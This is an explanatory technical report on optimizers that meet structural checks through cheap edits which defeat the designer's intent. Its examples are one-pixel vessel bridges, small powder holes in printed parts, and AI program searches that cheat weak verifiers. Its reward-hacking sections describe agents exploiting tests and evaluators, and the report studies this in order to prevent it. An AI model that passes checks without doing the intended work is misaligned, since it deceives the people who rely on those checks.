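# Structural constraints satisfied by cheap edits that violate their intent

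## What a structural constraint is and when an edit counts as cheap

A structural constraint is a requirement on a whole object. A drawing of a blood vessel should be connected, a machine part should hold together as one piece, and a computer program should give correct answers on every input. Looking at one pixel or one line of code cannot confirm such a property. Designers who want a computer to produce objects with the property usually write an automatic test for it and run a search for objects that pass. The search often ends at a cheap edit, which is a small change that makes the object pass the test without giving it what the designer wanted. Cheap edits occur in fields including medical imaging, engineering design, graphics, software repair, robotics and the training of language models.

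### Loss, reward and search

An optimizer is any process that searches for a better score. The most common one in machine learning is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the right ones. Google's teaching page *Linear regression* describes four steps: calculate the loss, find the direction to move the weights that lowers it, move them a small amount in that direction, and repeat until the loss stops falling. For a linear model, the loss has a single low point. For a neural network it usually has many, and the starting weights affect where gradient descent ends up.

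Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a loss. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent acts in an environment according to a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout. A reward that looks helpful can teach the wrong behavior. For example, Murphy notes that a soccer-playing agent given extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over and never try to win the match.

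Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and scores the results, without needing slopes or policies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that does this with computer programs. A language model rewrites the better-scoring programs, and an evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program and returns a number. A language model that retries a task until it passes a test is also an optimizer. Designers can steer some of these searches in words too. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in AlphaEvolve's prompt almost always led to significantly better results. But in all of these procedures, the score determines which changes count as improvements.

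### Soft penalties and the penalty weight

Ordinary scores tend to miss structure. Image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object, typically uses a loss that adds up errors pixel by pixel. *Beyond the Pixel-Wise Loss for Topology-Aware Delineation* (2017) shows several drawings of the same structure, each with 240 pixels flipped. The pixel-wise loss is identical for all of them, although some have far more breaks and stray specks than others. A few wrong pixels can cut a vessel in two while barely changing the loss.

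A designer who cares about the break has to add something to the loss. The usual addition is a soft penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The penalty weight λ sets how much breaking the constraint counts relative to everything else. A hard constraint, by contrast, rules out every candidate that breaks it, whatever its other merits.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that a penalty weight sets a trade-off and not a level of compliance. Their smallest example asks for the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. At the solution, sin x equals the limit. Minimizing the penalized version, cos x + c sin x, never gives that solution. The minimum is at π/2 for any c below 1, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit, and at 0 for any c above 1, where sin x is 0 and cos x is as large as it can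 be. Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, it took seven runs to search for the weight that would leave a network about half as dense.

They recommend methods that use an explicit limit. In the simplest of these, the weight rises during training for as long as the model breaks the constraint. This addresses unmet constraints, but not cases where an optimizer meets the constraint in a way nobody wanted.

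### The terms

The check is the computable test, loss or reward that stands in for the structural constraint during optimization. For a blood vessel, it might be a routine that counts separate pieces and reports a violation if there is more than one. The intent is the property the designer wanted the check to secure, such as a vessel wide enough to carry blood. The cost of an edit to the object is how much it worsens the rest of the score.

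The intended repair is the lowest-cost edit that satisfies both the check and the intent. An edit is cheap when it satisfies the check but not the intent, and costs the optimizer less than the intended repair.

Whether an output counts as a violation depends largely on the constraint's intent, which we assume the score does not fully measure. Someone has to be able to state that intent without looking at the result, or else every disappointing output would count as a violation. "Wide enough to carry blood" meets this requirement because a person with a ruler could check it.

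### A gap in a vessel

Suppose a segmentation program has drawn a vessel 10 pixels wide that stops and then resumes 5 pixels further on. The image shows no vessel in the gap, perhaps because of a blur, so every pixel the optimizer fills there adds 1 to the loss. The connectivity check adds λ if the vessel is in two pieces and nothing if it is in one.

Leaving the gap incurs a penalty of λ. A bridge one pixel wide fills 5 pixels and incurs a penalty of 5, while a full-width bridge fills 10 × 5 = 50 pixels and incurs a penalty of 50.

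When λ is 3, leaving the gap gives the lowest total loss. At exactly 5, the gap and the thin bridge tie. At 20, the thin bridge has the lowest loss, with 5 compared to 20 for the gap and 50 for the full bridge, and it still does when λ is a million. The full bridge never has the lowest loss, because both bridges satisfy the check and avoid the λ penalty, so their losses are 5 and 50 whatever the value of λ. A bridge w pixels wide has a loss of 5w, so each extra pixel of width adds 5 without reducing any other part of the loss.

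If the intent is a vessel of normal width, the full-width bridge is the intended repair and the thin one is a cheap edit. Real segmentation programs also make such cheap edits. *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation* (Li, Tai and Liu, 2026) shows a standard connectivity term joining vessel pieces with a line one pixel wide.

Suppose the designer now adds a penalty μ for every missing pixel of width. The thin bridge lacks 9 of the 10 pixels at each of 5 positions, which adds a penalty of 45μ, while the gap lacks all 50 pixels, which adds 50μ.

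| Option | Cost with λ only | Cost with λ and μ | Total at λ = 20, μ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 20, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap | λ | λ + 50μ | 45 | 120 |
| Thin bridge | 5 | 5 + 45μ | 27.5 | 95 |
| Full bridge | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The full bridge has a lower loss than the thin one when 5 + 45μ is more than 50, that is, when μ exceeds 1. It then also has a lower loss than the gap, whose loss is 50μ. Bridges of intermediate width do not help the optimizer, because a bridge w pixels wide has a loss of 5w + 5(10 − w)μ, which rises steadily with w when μ is below 1 and falls steadily when μ is above 1. The outcome therefore jumps from the thinnest bridge to the widest at μ = 1, the same kind of jump as in the cosine example. The threshold is 1 because filling a pixel adds 1 to the loss, so the penalty for leaving it out has to be larger than that.

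Small details of the new penalty can change which design wins. If the designer had penalized missing width only on bridges, reasoning that a gap already incurs λ, the gap would again have the lowest total at λ = 20 and μ = 2, with 20 against 50 for the full bridge and 95 for the thin one. Under that rule, the full bridge wins only when λ is above 50 and μ is above 1.

The repair also requires the designer to know that the vessel should be 10 pixels wide, and a penalty μ above 1 per missing pixel outweighs the image wherever it applies. If the vessel actually narrows to 4 pixels at some point, as a diseased one may, filling in the 6 missing pixels at each position increases the mismatch with the image by 6 but reduces the penalty by 6μ, so the optimizer removes the narrowing. A better penalty would depend on the vessel's actual width at each position, which is harder to compute.

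### What raising the weight can do

In the vessel example, the optimizer ignores the constraint when its weight λ is below 5. Above 5, it satisfies the constraint with whichever edit worsens the rest of the objective least, and raising λ further doesn't change that.

Advice to practitioners often concerns ignored constraints. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, warns that a search maximizing Score − w × Penalty may reach a higher total by ignoring the constraints. It recommends raising the penalty weight substantially and, if that fails, adding a sentence to the problem description that declares violators invalid regardless of score. This is sound advice for a vessel with λ at 3, but neither step changes anything when λ is 20, because the thin bridge violates no stated constraint.

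The larger penalties suggested elsewhere in the documentation make no difference to this case. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* suggests a flat penalty, such as minus a trillion, for programs that fail basic validation, for instance because they do not compile. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says to keep correctness as a hard gate outside the reward, so that a wrong candidate gets a failure score however fast it runs. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead suggests expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties, because a candidate that passes four tests out of five then scores better than one that passes none, and the search can improve gradually. Which approach is better for the search is an open question, but the choice doesn't affect the thin bridge, because an edit that passes the check incurs no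 penalty under either scheme. The rising weight that Ramirez and colleagues describe wouldn't help either, because the thin bridge would appear once the weight passed 5, and nothing would then raise the weight further.

Google's guidance offers more than one remedy. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* works through a game-playing example where the score is matches won plus w times the share of available points scored. Keeping w below 1 ensures that one more match won always outranks any number of points. The reasoning behind μ is the same: set the weight by comparing how much two particular outcomes change the score. For programs that exploit faults in the evaluator, the guidance on reward hacking also prescribes changes to the evaluator, such as fixed random seeds, a scan for forbidden functions and a second run on the same input.

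Georgiev and colleagues, mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, similarly concluded that the evaluation has to be robust. They report what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source of it was a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, which their verifier tested only at discrete points. A function can be positive at every tested point and negative between them, and penalizing violations at the tested points more heavily does not prevent this. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a program that verifies solutions to a graph problem. The main difficulty was stopping it from producing a verifier that was faster because it was wrong. They tested each candidate's answers on a synthetic dataset and had a separate language model certify its correctness. The resulting verifier ran 10,000 times faster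 on instances of a given size.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation behind this problem when he wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The thin bridge fits the extremal kind, in which optimization pushes into cases where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. When human experts draw connected vessels, the vessels are nearly always wide enough too. No expert would draw a one-pixel line across a gap, so their drawings contain no examples that would reveal the problem.

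The amount of harm that follows is a separate question. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. The vessel is outside their statistical setting, but it behaves more like the weak form because increasing the weight past λ = 5 makes the drawing neither better nor worse.

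For reinforcement learning there is an exact definition. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, took two reward functions, one of which can be thought of as the proxy and the other as the true reward. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

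J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that moving from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because whenever it ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another, the true reward for that set is no lower.

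The definition of unhackability is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stationary policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The vessel example illustrates why. With λ = 20 and μ = 2, the proxy scores are −120 for the gap, −95 for the thin bridge and −50 for the full one. If the true values are 0, 1 and 10, the two rankings agree on these three options. But a policy that leaves the gap four times in five and draws the full bridge otherwise has an expected proxy score of −106, worse than the thin bridge's −95, and an expected true value of 2, better than the thin bridge's 1. Allowing this policy makes the pair hackable, although the best policy under the proxy is still the best under the true reward. For a finite set of policies that do not all behave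 alike, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

A cheap edit yields a hackable pair whenever the true reward ranks the intended repair above the edit, because the proxy ranks the edit higher. But not every hackable pair involves a cheap edit. When λ is 3, the proxy scores the gap above the full bridge, so the pair is hackable even though the optimizer has only ignored the constraint and made no edit. The definition of hackability also doesn't cover which policies an optimizer is likely to reach, and Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The notion of a cheap edit is narrower and also depends on how little the edit takes to make, which gives some hope of predicting it.

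*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the 2022 definition. If the base policy is a program that leaves the gap, and a doctor finds the thin bridge slightly more useful than the gap, the bridge is not reward hacking under the 2024 definition. It is still a cheap edit, because cheap edits are judged against the intended repair, not the starting point.

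The term reward hacking is broader still in current work on language models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses it to cover manipulating a test environment, exploiting visible test cases and putting too little effort into qualities that nobody measures, and warns against pooling these into one rate. Missing width belongs with the unmeasured qualities. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a study of AI agents' reliability, uses terms closer to those in this report. It classes a strategy as an exploit if it is meant to pass the checks rather than make the intended repair, for example by substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. A cheap edit need not be intentional, since gradient descent, which has no intentions, also draws thin bridges.

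### Overfitting and legitimate small repairs

A cheap edit differs from overfitting, in which a model matches peculiarities of its training data and then does worse on new data. Constraints can be overfitted too, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a constraint satisfied in training may not hold elsewhere. A cheap edit, however, may keep passing the check on every new image, because a program that has learned to draw thin bridges will draw them there too. Measuring the width of the bridges would reveal the failure even in the training images. Validating winning programs on held-out data, as Google Cloud advises, will therefore catch overfitting, but it will catch a cheap edit only if the held-out test measures something closer to the intent. The two failures can also occur together. A program that stores the expected answers to its tests passes the check without solving the problem, and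 it fails on new inputs.

An edit's small size is also no evidence that it violates the intent. If the vessel in the example were a capillary one pixel wide, the bridge that costs 5 would restore it completely, as intended. Correcting a single wrong character in a program may likewise fix the whole fault. The definition uses cost only to compare an edit that violates the intent with the lowest-cost edit that satisfies it.

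This definition also doesn't depend on whether the optimizer broke a rule. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts reward hacking by the act, so an agent that alters prohibited parts of the tests has hacked even if its final answer is correct. The paper uses this criterion because its policy for the agent prohibits actions regardless of outcome, and the criterion is the natural choice for enforcing such a policy. An agent that edits a test and also repairs the program properly has broken the policy, but its repair is not a cheap edit.

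## Medical and road images joined by lines one pixel wide

A segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel in an image belongs to a structure such as a vessel or a road. Keeping only the pixels above a threshold, usually 0.5, produces a drawing of the structure. Two kept pixels belong to the same connected component if a path of neighboring kept pixels joins them. The Betti number β₀ is the number of connected components in the drawing, and β₁ is the number of holes. A correct drawing of one unbranched vessel has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0. The muscle wall of the heart's left ventricle looks like a ring in cross-section, so both numbers are 1.

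Betti numbers make a poor loss because they are whole numbers. Raising a gap pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves β₀ at 2, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Persistent homology avoids this problem by using every threshold at once.

### Components that appear and merge

The grid below shows a network's output for a vessel three pixels wide, with a gap in the third column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
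|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Bottom | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

As the threshold drops from 1 toward 0, the pixel at 0.95 appears first and starts a component, which the rest of the left side gradually joins. At 0.88 a pixel with no kept neighbors appears on the right and starts a second component. At 0.30 the middle pixel of the gap appears and merges the two components. By convention, the younger one dies, with a birth of 0.88, a death of 0.30 and a lifetime of 0.58, the difference between them. The drawing is in two pieces because the usual threshold of 0.5 falls within that lifetime.

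Unlike β₀, the lifetime responds to small changes. Raising the gap pixel to 0.31 shortens the lifetime to 0.57. The gap pixels at 0.20 and 0.10 don't affect it because the two sides have already merged by the time those pixels appear.

### A gradient that reaches two pixels

Hu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation*, built a loss from these births and deaths and added it, with a penalty weight, to an ordinary pixel-wise loss. They pair each component or hole in the network's output with one in the correct drawing, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance:

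L = Σ (b − b\*)² + (d − d\*)²

Here b and d are a feature's birth and death, and b\* and d\* are those of its partner. A feature without a partner counts as noise, and its target is the nearest point with a lifetime of zero. In the grid, the correct drawing has one component, so the right-hand component has no partner. Its birth and death are 0.88 and 0.30, and the target for both is their midpoint, 0.59. The loss is 0.29² + 0.29², or about 0.17.

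Every birth and death is the output value at one particular pixel. If f(x) is the output at pixel x, and the feature is born at pixel x_b and dies at pixel x_d, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the network's weights ω:

∇L = Σ 2(b − b\*) ∂f(x_b)/∂ω + 2(d − d\*) ∂f(x_d)/∂ω

In the grid, the slope is 0.58 at the pixel with value 0.88 and −0.58 at the pixel with value 0.30. It is zero at the other thirteen because they don't appear in the formula. If gradient descent acted directly on the pixels with a step size of 0.1, it would lower 0.88 to 0.822 and raise 0.30 to 0.358. A few more steps would raise the gap pixel above 0.5 and make the drawing one piece, but the pixels above and below the new bridge would still be at 0.20 and 0.10.

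Hu and colleagues prove that when their loss is zero, the drawing has the same Betti numbers as the correct one. A bridge one pixel wide meets that standard, and erasing a piece can too. If the right side of the grid were a single pixel at 0.60, that pixel and the gap pixel would both move toward 0.45, and the right side would disappear from the drawing.

A real network can't adjust one output pixel alone, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. A training step that raises the gap pixel's value tends to raise the values of similar pixels nearby, and the pixel-wise loss acts on all of them. The topological loss therefore doesn't force a network to draw a thin line, but it doesn't favor a wider one either.

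*Explicit topological priors for deep-learning based image segmentation using persistent homology* (Clough, Oksuz and colleagues, 2019) spreads the gradient over more pixels. Its method needs only the Betti numbers the result should have, not a correct drawing. For the ring of heart muscle, it finds the pixel where the ring closes, sets it to 1, recalculates the homology and finds the next one, until it has k pixels. It does the same for the pixels that keep the hole open. The paper uses k = 5, so the gradient reaches ten pixels per image. This helps with long gaps, but each extra pixel is the next weakest link along the ring. A ring one pixel thick closes as well as a thick one, so nothing in the procedure favors selecting the pixels beside the path.

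They tested the method on heart scans that they had deliberately degraded. With 100 labeled scans for training, 89.0% of an ordinary network's drawings had the right Betti numbers. Adding the topological gradient from 400 unlabeled scans raised this to 91.8% at a penalty weight of 1 and 95.5% at a weight of 3. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct drawing and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.802 for the ordinary network, 0.803 at a weight of 1 and 0.792 at a weight of 3.

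### Thin lines and a width-aware loss

Li and colleagues describe the resulting small edit most directly. Two regions are connected in the mathematical sense as soon as they share a single point, which in an image is one pixel. In their vessel example, from a collection of retina photographs called CHASEDB1, adding a persistent homology term to U-Net, a standard network, produced the one-pixel line. Such a line could distort a calculation of blood flow or a doctor's diagnosis. On a map, a road's width matters for route planning.

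They report that these lines usually appear when a classical segmentation method, which adjusts the pixel values directly, includes persistent homology. For trained networks, they say only that very thin lines may occur. One would expect this difference if shared weights blur the gradient. They illustrate both cases with pictures but don't count how often the lines appear.

Their remedy changes the values that enter the loss, replacing a pixel's value with a smooth maximum over its neighborhood at a birth and a smooth minimum at a death. The gradient at a death then spreads over the neighborhood, and a pixel with value u receives a share proportional to e^(−u/ε), where ε controls the smoothing. With their setting of ε = 0.0625 and a radius of one pixel, the gap pixel at 0.10 in the grid would receive about 80% of the gradient, the one at 0.20 about 16% and the one at 0.30 only 3%, so most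 of the gradient would go to pixels that the original loss never reaches.

They trained four networks with each of the two losses and with neither, and compared the results. The table gives the average error in the number of pieces for neuron membranes and in the number of holes for bladder walls.

| Network | Membranes: neither | Membranes: plain | Membranes: width-aware | Bladder: neither | Bladder: plain | Bladder: width-aware |
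|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PottsMGNet | 0.293 | 0.309 | 0.292 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.333 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| UNet++ | 0.269 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| SegFormer | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 0.067 |

The width-aware loss beat plain persistent homology in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gain was for SegFormer on bladder walls, where miscounted holes fell from 22 to 8 over 120 test images. The membrane test set had only six images, and the differences there were small. Plain persistent homology did worse than no topological term in three of the eight cases.

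These numbers are weak evidence about thin bridges, since a one-pixel bridge also gives the right count. Li and colleagues also report how well the outlines match. The width-aware loss mostly does better on these measures, but they summarize the whole outline, so one bad bridge hardly affects them. Results for vessels and roads appear only as pictures. The neighborhood's radius is also chosen in advance and is the same everywhere. With a radius of one pixel, a bridge three pixels wide could satisfy the loss even where the vessel is ten pixels wide. Li and colleagues plan to have a network predict the right width at each place.

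### Spreading the gradient over the whole shape

Gradient localization is the concentration of the gradient in a few places. Kanno and Shimada (2026), in *Hodge Spectral Surrogates for Topology-Constrained Optimization*, try to avoid it by calculating Betti numbers differently. For β₀, the number of connected components, they use the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly each pair of points is linked. β₀ equals the number of zero eigenvalues of this matrix.

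Two points joined by a link of strength w show how this becomes a smooth loss. Their matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 2w. One of the paper's filters replaces each eigenvalue s with e^(−s/τ), which is 1 when s is zero and shrinks quickly as s grows. The sum for the two points is 1 + e^(−2w/τ), which falls from 2 toward 1 as the link strengthens. For larger shapes, the sum and its gradient depend on every link in the matrix. Similar matrices, called Hodge Laplacians, can be used to count holes.

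This loss does respond to width, but the benefit of each added link shrinks quickly. If m equal links join the same two points, the sum is 1 + e^(−2mw/τ), which falls as m rises. With τ = 0.5 and links at full strength, one link brings the sum to 1.018 and a second to 1.0003. A pixel-wise loss that penalizes the second link even slightly would outweigh that gain. The paper's guarantee likewise covers only the Betti number, which one link is enough to fix.

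In tests on 15 random sets of points, the 10% of points with the largest gradients held 54% of the total gradient under persistent homology and 21 to 22% under the two versions of the new loss. The new loss was also steadier when two loops were nearly tied for the longest lifetime. In that case, a small change could switch the persistent-homology gradient from one loop to the other. Relative to the range of each loss, the slope jumped by 11.0 for persistent homology and 1.5 for the new loss.

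Kanno and Shimada haven't tried the method on images. With 100 points, one gradient calculation took 82 to 110 seconds, compared to 7 seconds for persistent homology. They attribute the slowness to their unoptimized code, but the method would have to become far faster before anyone could train a segmentation network with it. Even the small patches that Hu and colleagues trained on, 65 pixels on a side, contain 4,225 pixels.

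### Losses that use the labeled shape

Other remedies avoid persistent homology and compare the network's output with a human-labeled image. The best known, clDice, measures how much of the predicted skeleton (the thin center line of a shape) lies inside the labeled vessel and how much of the labeled skeleton lies inside the predicted vessel. A line one pixel wide along the center of a gap satisfies both measures perfectly. An entire vessel drawn one pixel wide would too, so clDice needs an additional pixel-wise loss to preserve the width.

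In *ContextLoss*, Schacht, Greving and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier losses for acting on single pixels or on lines one pixel wide. Their method finds the stretches of the labeled skeleton that the network missed and gives extra weight to all the labeled pixels closest to them, so the weight covers the full width of a gap. But the extra weight stops once the prediction covers the skeleton, which a line one pixel wide can do.

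In practice the networks erred in the other direction. On retina photographs, the strongest setting of ContextLoss left 44% fewer missed connections than clDice, but the Dice score fell from 82.2 to 80.6 on a 100-point scale. On satellite images of roads, missed connections fell by 30% and the Dice score fell from 79.5 to 79.1. Schacht and colleagues attribute the lower Dice scores mainly to lines drawn too thick. Pushing up predictions along whole stretches of vessel probably trains a network to draw thicker lines everywhere. The measure of missed connections doesn't reflect this, because it discards every predicted pixel outside the label before counting pieces.

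*Topograph* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2024) overlays the prediction on the label and divides the result into correct and incorrect regions. Its loss ignores any incorrect region that touches exactly one correct piece of the structure and one correct piece of background, since fixing it wouldn't change the topology. The gap in the grid touches correct vessel on both sides, so the loss penalizes it. The loss raises all three pixels in the gap equally, and after an increase of 0.20 their values are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The middle pixel now joins the two sides. Each remaining pixel touches one piece of vessel and one of background, so the loss drops to zero and leaves a bridge one pixel wide.

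Topograph rules out some errors that Hu and colleagues' loss allows. When only the Betti numbers have to match, an extra vessel in one place can offset a missing vessel in another. Lux and colleagues prove that when Topograph's loss is zero, the features match in position as well as number. Their loss is also up to five times faster to compute than losses based on persistent homology.

A simpler method comes closest to penalizing a thin bridge directly. In *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation*, Valverde, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) replace the network's output at each vessel pixel during training with the lowest output among the vessel pixels in a small window around it. Background pixels get the highest output among their background neighbors. An ordinary loss is then applied. With a window three pixels across, the pixel at 0.10 in the grid supplies the value for six pixels, the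 one at 0.20 for three, and the one at 0.30 for none. Training therefore raises the outputs at the edges of the gap first. A one-pixel bridge through a wide gap doesn't lower the loss, because every pixel on it takes the low value of a neighbor that is still missing.

On FIVES, another set of retina photographs, this reduced the average miscount of vessel pieces from 10.8 to 6.9 when combined with an ordinary loss. It also reduced the miscount from 8.1 to 6.4 for the loss of Hu and colleagues, and from 36.6 to 5.4 for clDice. The poor result for clDice alone conflicts with the tests by Schacht and colleagues, where clDice missed fewer connections than an ordinary loss, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

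The method has no term for connectivity, and a network trained with it can still leave gaps. It also relies on every pixel being labeled correctly. Across 13 datasets it usually helped, but it made results worse for multiple sclerosis lesions, which were the smallest structures in the group labeled "non-tubular."

### Scores that misreport topology

Nearly all these comparisons rely on counting pieces or holes, which can't distinguish a thin bridge from a full-width repair. The counts themselves can also be wrong. Berger, Lux and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation*, found that results depend on whether pixels that touch only at a corner count as neighbors. In DRIVE, a widely used set of retina photographs, the labeled vessels form 132 pieces if such pixels count as neighbors and 18,850 if they don't. Most of the papers the team examined don't state which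 rule they used.

The choice of whether diagonally touching pixels count as connected can reverse a ranking. On images of brain tissue, an ordinary Dice loss ranked last of six methods at counting connected pieces under the more suitable rule and second under the other. Across the six measures related to topology, the rankings under the two rules had an average correlation of −0.63. The rule also affects which small edits pass, since a diagonal line of pixels forms a bridge only if diagonal contact counts. Otherwise, each pixel is a separate piece.

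Errors in the labels add to the problem. Berger and colleagues removed background specks of five pixels or fewer from the DRIVE labels, most of which had no anatomical meaning, and concluded that such artifacts can account for up to 43% of the measured topological error. They also object to adding errors in pieces and errors in holes together. In one example, a drawing with 10 errors is better for tracing the vessel network than one with 2, because the 10 errors are only meaningless background specks that were filled in, while the drawing with 2 errors has detached vessels. They recommend reporting each kind of error separately, along with a measure of overlap.

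That advice would make the counts more reliable, but it wouldn't reveal thin bridges. None of the result tables discussed here includes a comparison of a new connection's width with that of the structure on either side.

### Vessels that really are one pixel wide

One defense of the original losses is that a thin bridge is sometimes correct, as it was for the one-pixel capillary. The smallest vessels in DRIVE are so fine that their pixels touch only at the corners. When Valverde and colleagues shrank the FIVES photographs from 2,048 pixels on a side to 256, the median vessel width fell from 9.69 pixels to 1.00. At that size, a width-aware loss with a radius of one pixel could make a typical vessel three times too thick. Shrinking the labels also increased the average number of disconnected pieces per image from 4.4 to 69, so even requiring connectivity becomes doubtful.

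The reply is right about small vessels, and it rules out any fixed minimum width in pixels. But it doesn't justify a one-pixel line between two wide stretches of vessel, which is what Li and colleagues object to. Valverde and colleagues also have some evidence that the best window size depends on the structure. Their method counted pieces most accurately with a 9-pixel window for vessels with a median width of 9.69 pixels, and with a 7-pixel window for a median of 7.23. For a median of 4.70, windows of 5 and 7 pixels did about equally well.

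## Engineering parts that meet a cavity or connection rule with a small hole or thin link

Unlike a segmentation network, an engineering design program often has no image or labeled drawing to match and must generate the shape itself. In topology optimization, a program chooses where to put material inside a given space so that a part is as stiff as possible for a given weight. A common version divides the space into small elements and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The program simulates the part under load and calculates its compliance, a measure of how much it deforms (lower means stiffer). It then calculates how each density affects the compliance, adjusts the densities within a limit on total volume, and repeats until the shape stops changing much.

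Intermediate densities give the search gradients to follow, but factories can't make half-dense metal. Programs usually discourage these densities by making an element's stiffness proportional to a power of its density, often the cube. With the cube, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid element but provides an eighth of the stiffness.

A stiff design may still be impossible to make. Laser powder bed fusion, a common way to 3D print metal, spreads thin layers of powder and melts part of each layer to build up the shape. Unmelted powder fills every void and has to come out at the end, but a sealed cavity traps it. A piece of material attached to nothing carries no load and falls away from the finished part. Designers therefore add two structural constraints: every void must connect to the outside, and all the solid material must form one piece.

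### A sealed cavity as a hot spot

Counts of cavities and islands, like the Betti numbers of a drawing, give gradient descent no slope to follow. Engineers often get around this by simulating an imaginary physical process alongside the real one. Yamada and Noguchi (2021), in *Topology optimization with a closed cavity exclusion constraint for additive manufacturing*, use imaginary heat to find sealed cavities. In the voids, their temperature p satisfies

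−∇·(a∇p) = 1 − p,

and p is 0 on the boundaries that lead outside. The right-hand side is a heat source that pushes every void toward a temperature of 1. The coefficient a is large in the voids and tiny in the solid material, which has no source, so heat moves easily through voids and hardly at all through walls. A void that is open to the outside loses its heat and stays near 0, while a sealed void heats up to nearly 1. The program adds up the temperature over the whole space, aims for a total of zero, and calculates how adding or removing material at each point would change that total.

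A simplified calculation shows how narrow an opening can be. Suppose a flat part one unit across contains a square cavity 0.2 units on a side, connected to the outside by a channel of length 0.1 and width w. If the temperature in the cavity is uniform, the source supplies heat at a rate of 0.04(1 − p) and the channel carries it away at a rate of awp/0.1. Setting these equal gives p = 1/(1 + 250aw).

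| Channel width | Temperature at a = 1 | Temperature at a = 10 | Temperature at a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

At a = 100, a channel 1% as wide as the part removes 99.6% of the violation, and one five times wider removes only 0.3 percentage points more. Yamada and Noguchi recommend values of a between 100 and 1,000 and note that a roughly controls the smallest slit that counts as open. Their gradient also points toward slightly widening slits that already pass, but in this calculation doing so would reduce the violation very little.

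### A small hole to the outside

Yamada and Noguchi tested the method on two parts. The first was a block that had to support a load on top. Without the cavity rule, the program produced a plate-like structure with a sealed cavity. Adding the rule changed the structure to columns and raised compliance by only 0.1%, from 0.13597 to 0.13611. The second part had to carry away heat generated inside it, and the designs with and without the rule were almost identical. Both had a space at the center of the bottom surface, but the rule added a small hole connecting it to the outside.

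Yamada and Noguchi present this as a success because the design met the rule with only minor changes. But if the powder can't get out through the hole, the design meets the rule without serving its purpose. They don't give the hole's width, and they printed the load-bearing part rather than the second one, so their experiment doesn't show whether the powder comes out. Printing the second part, shaking out the powder and weighing the part would settle this, since trapped powder would make it heavier than designed. They also warn that making a small hole for powder adds manufacturing steps and reduces performance, although they seem to mean holes added after the design is finished.

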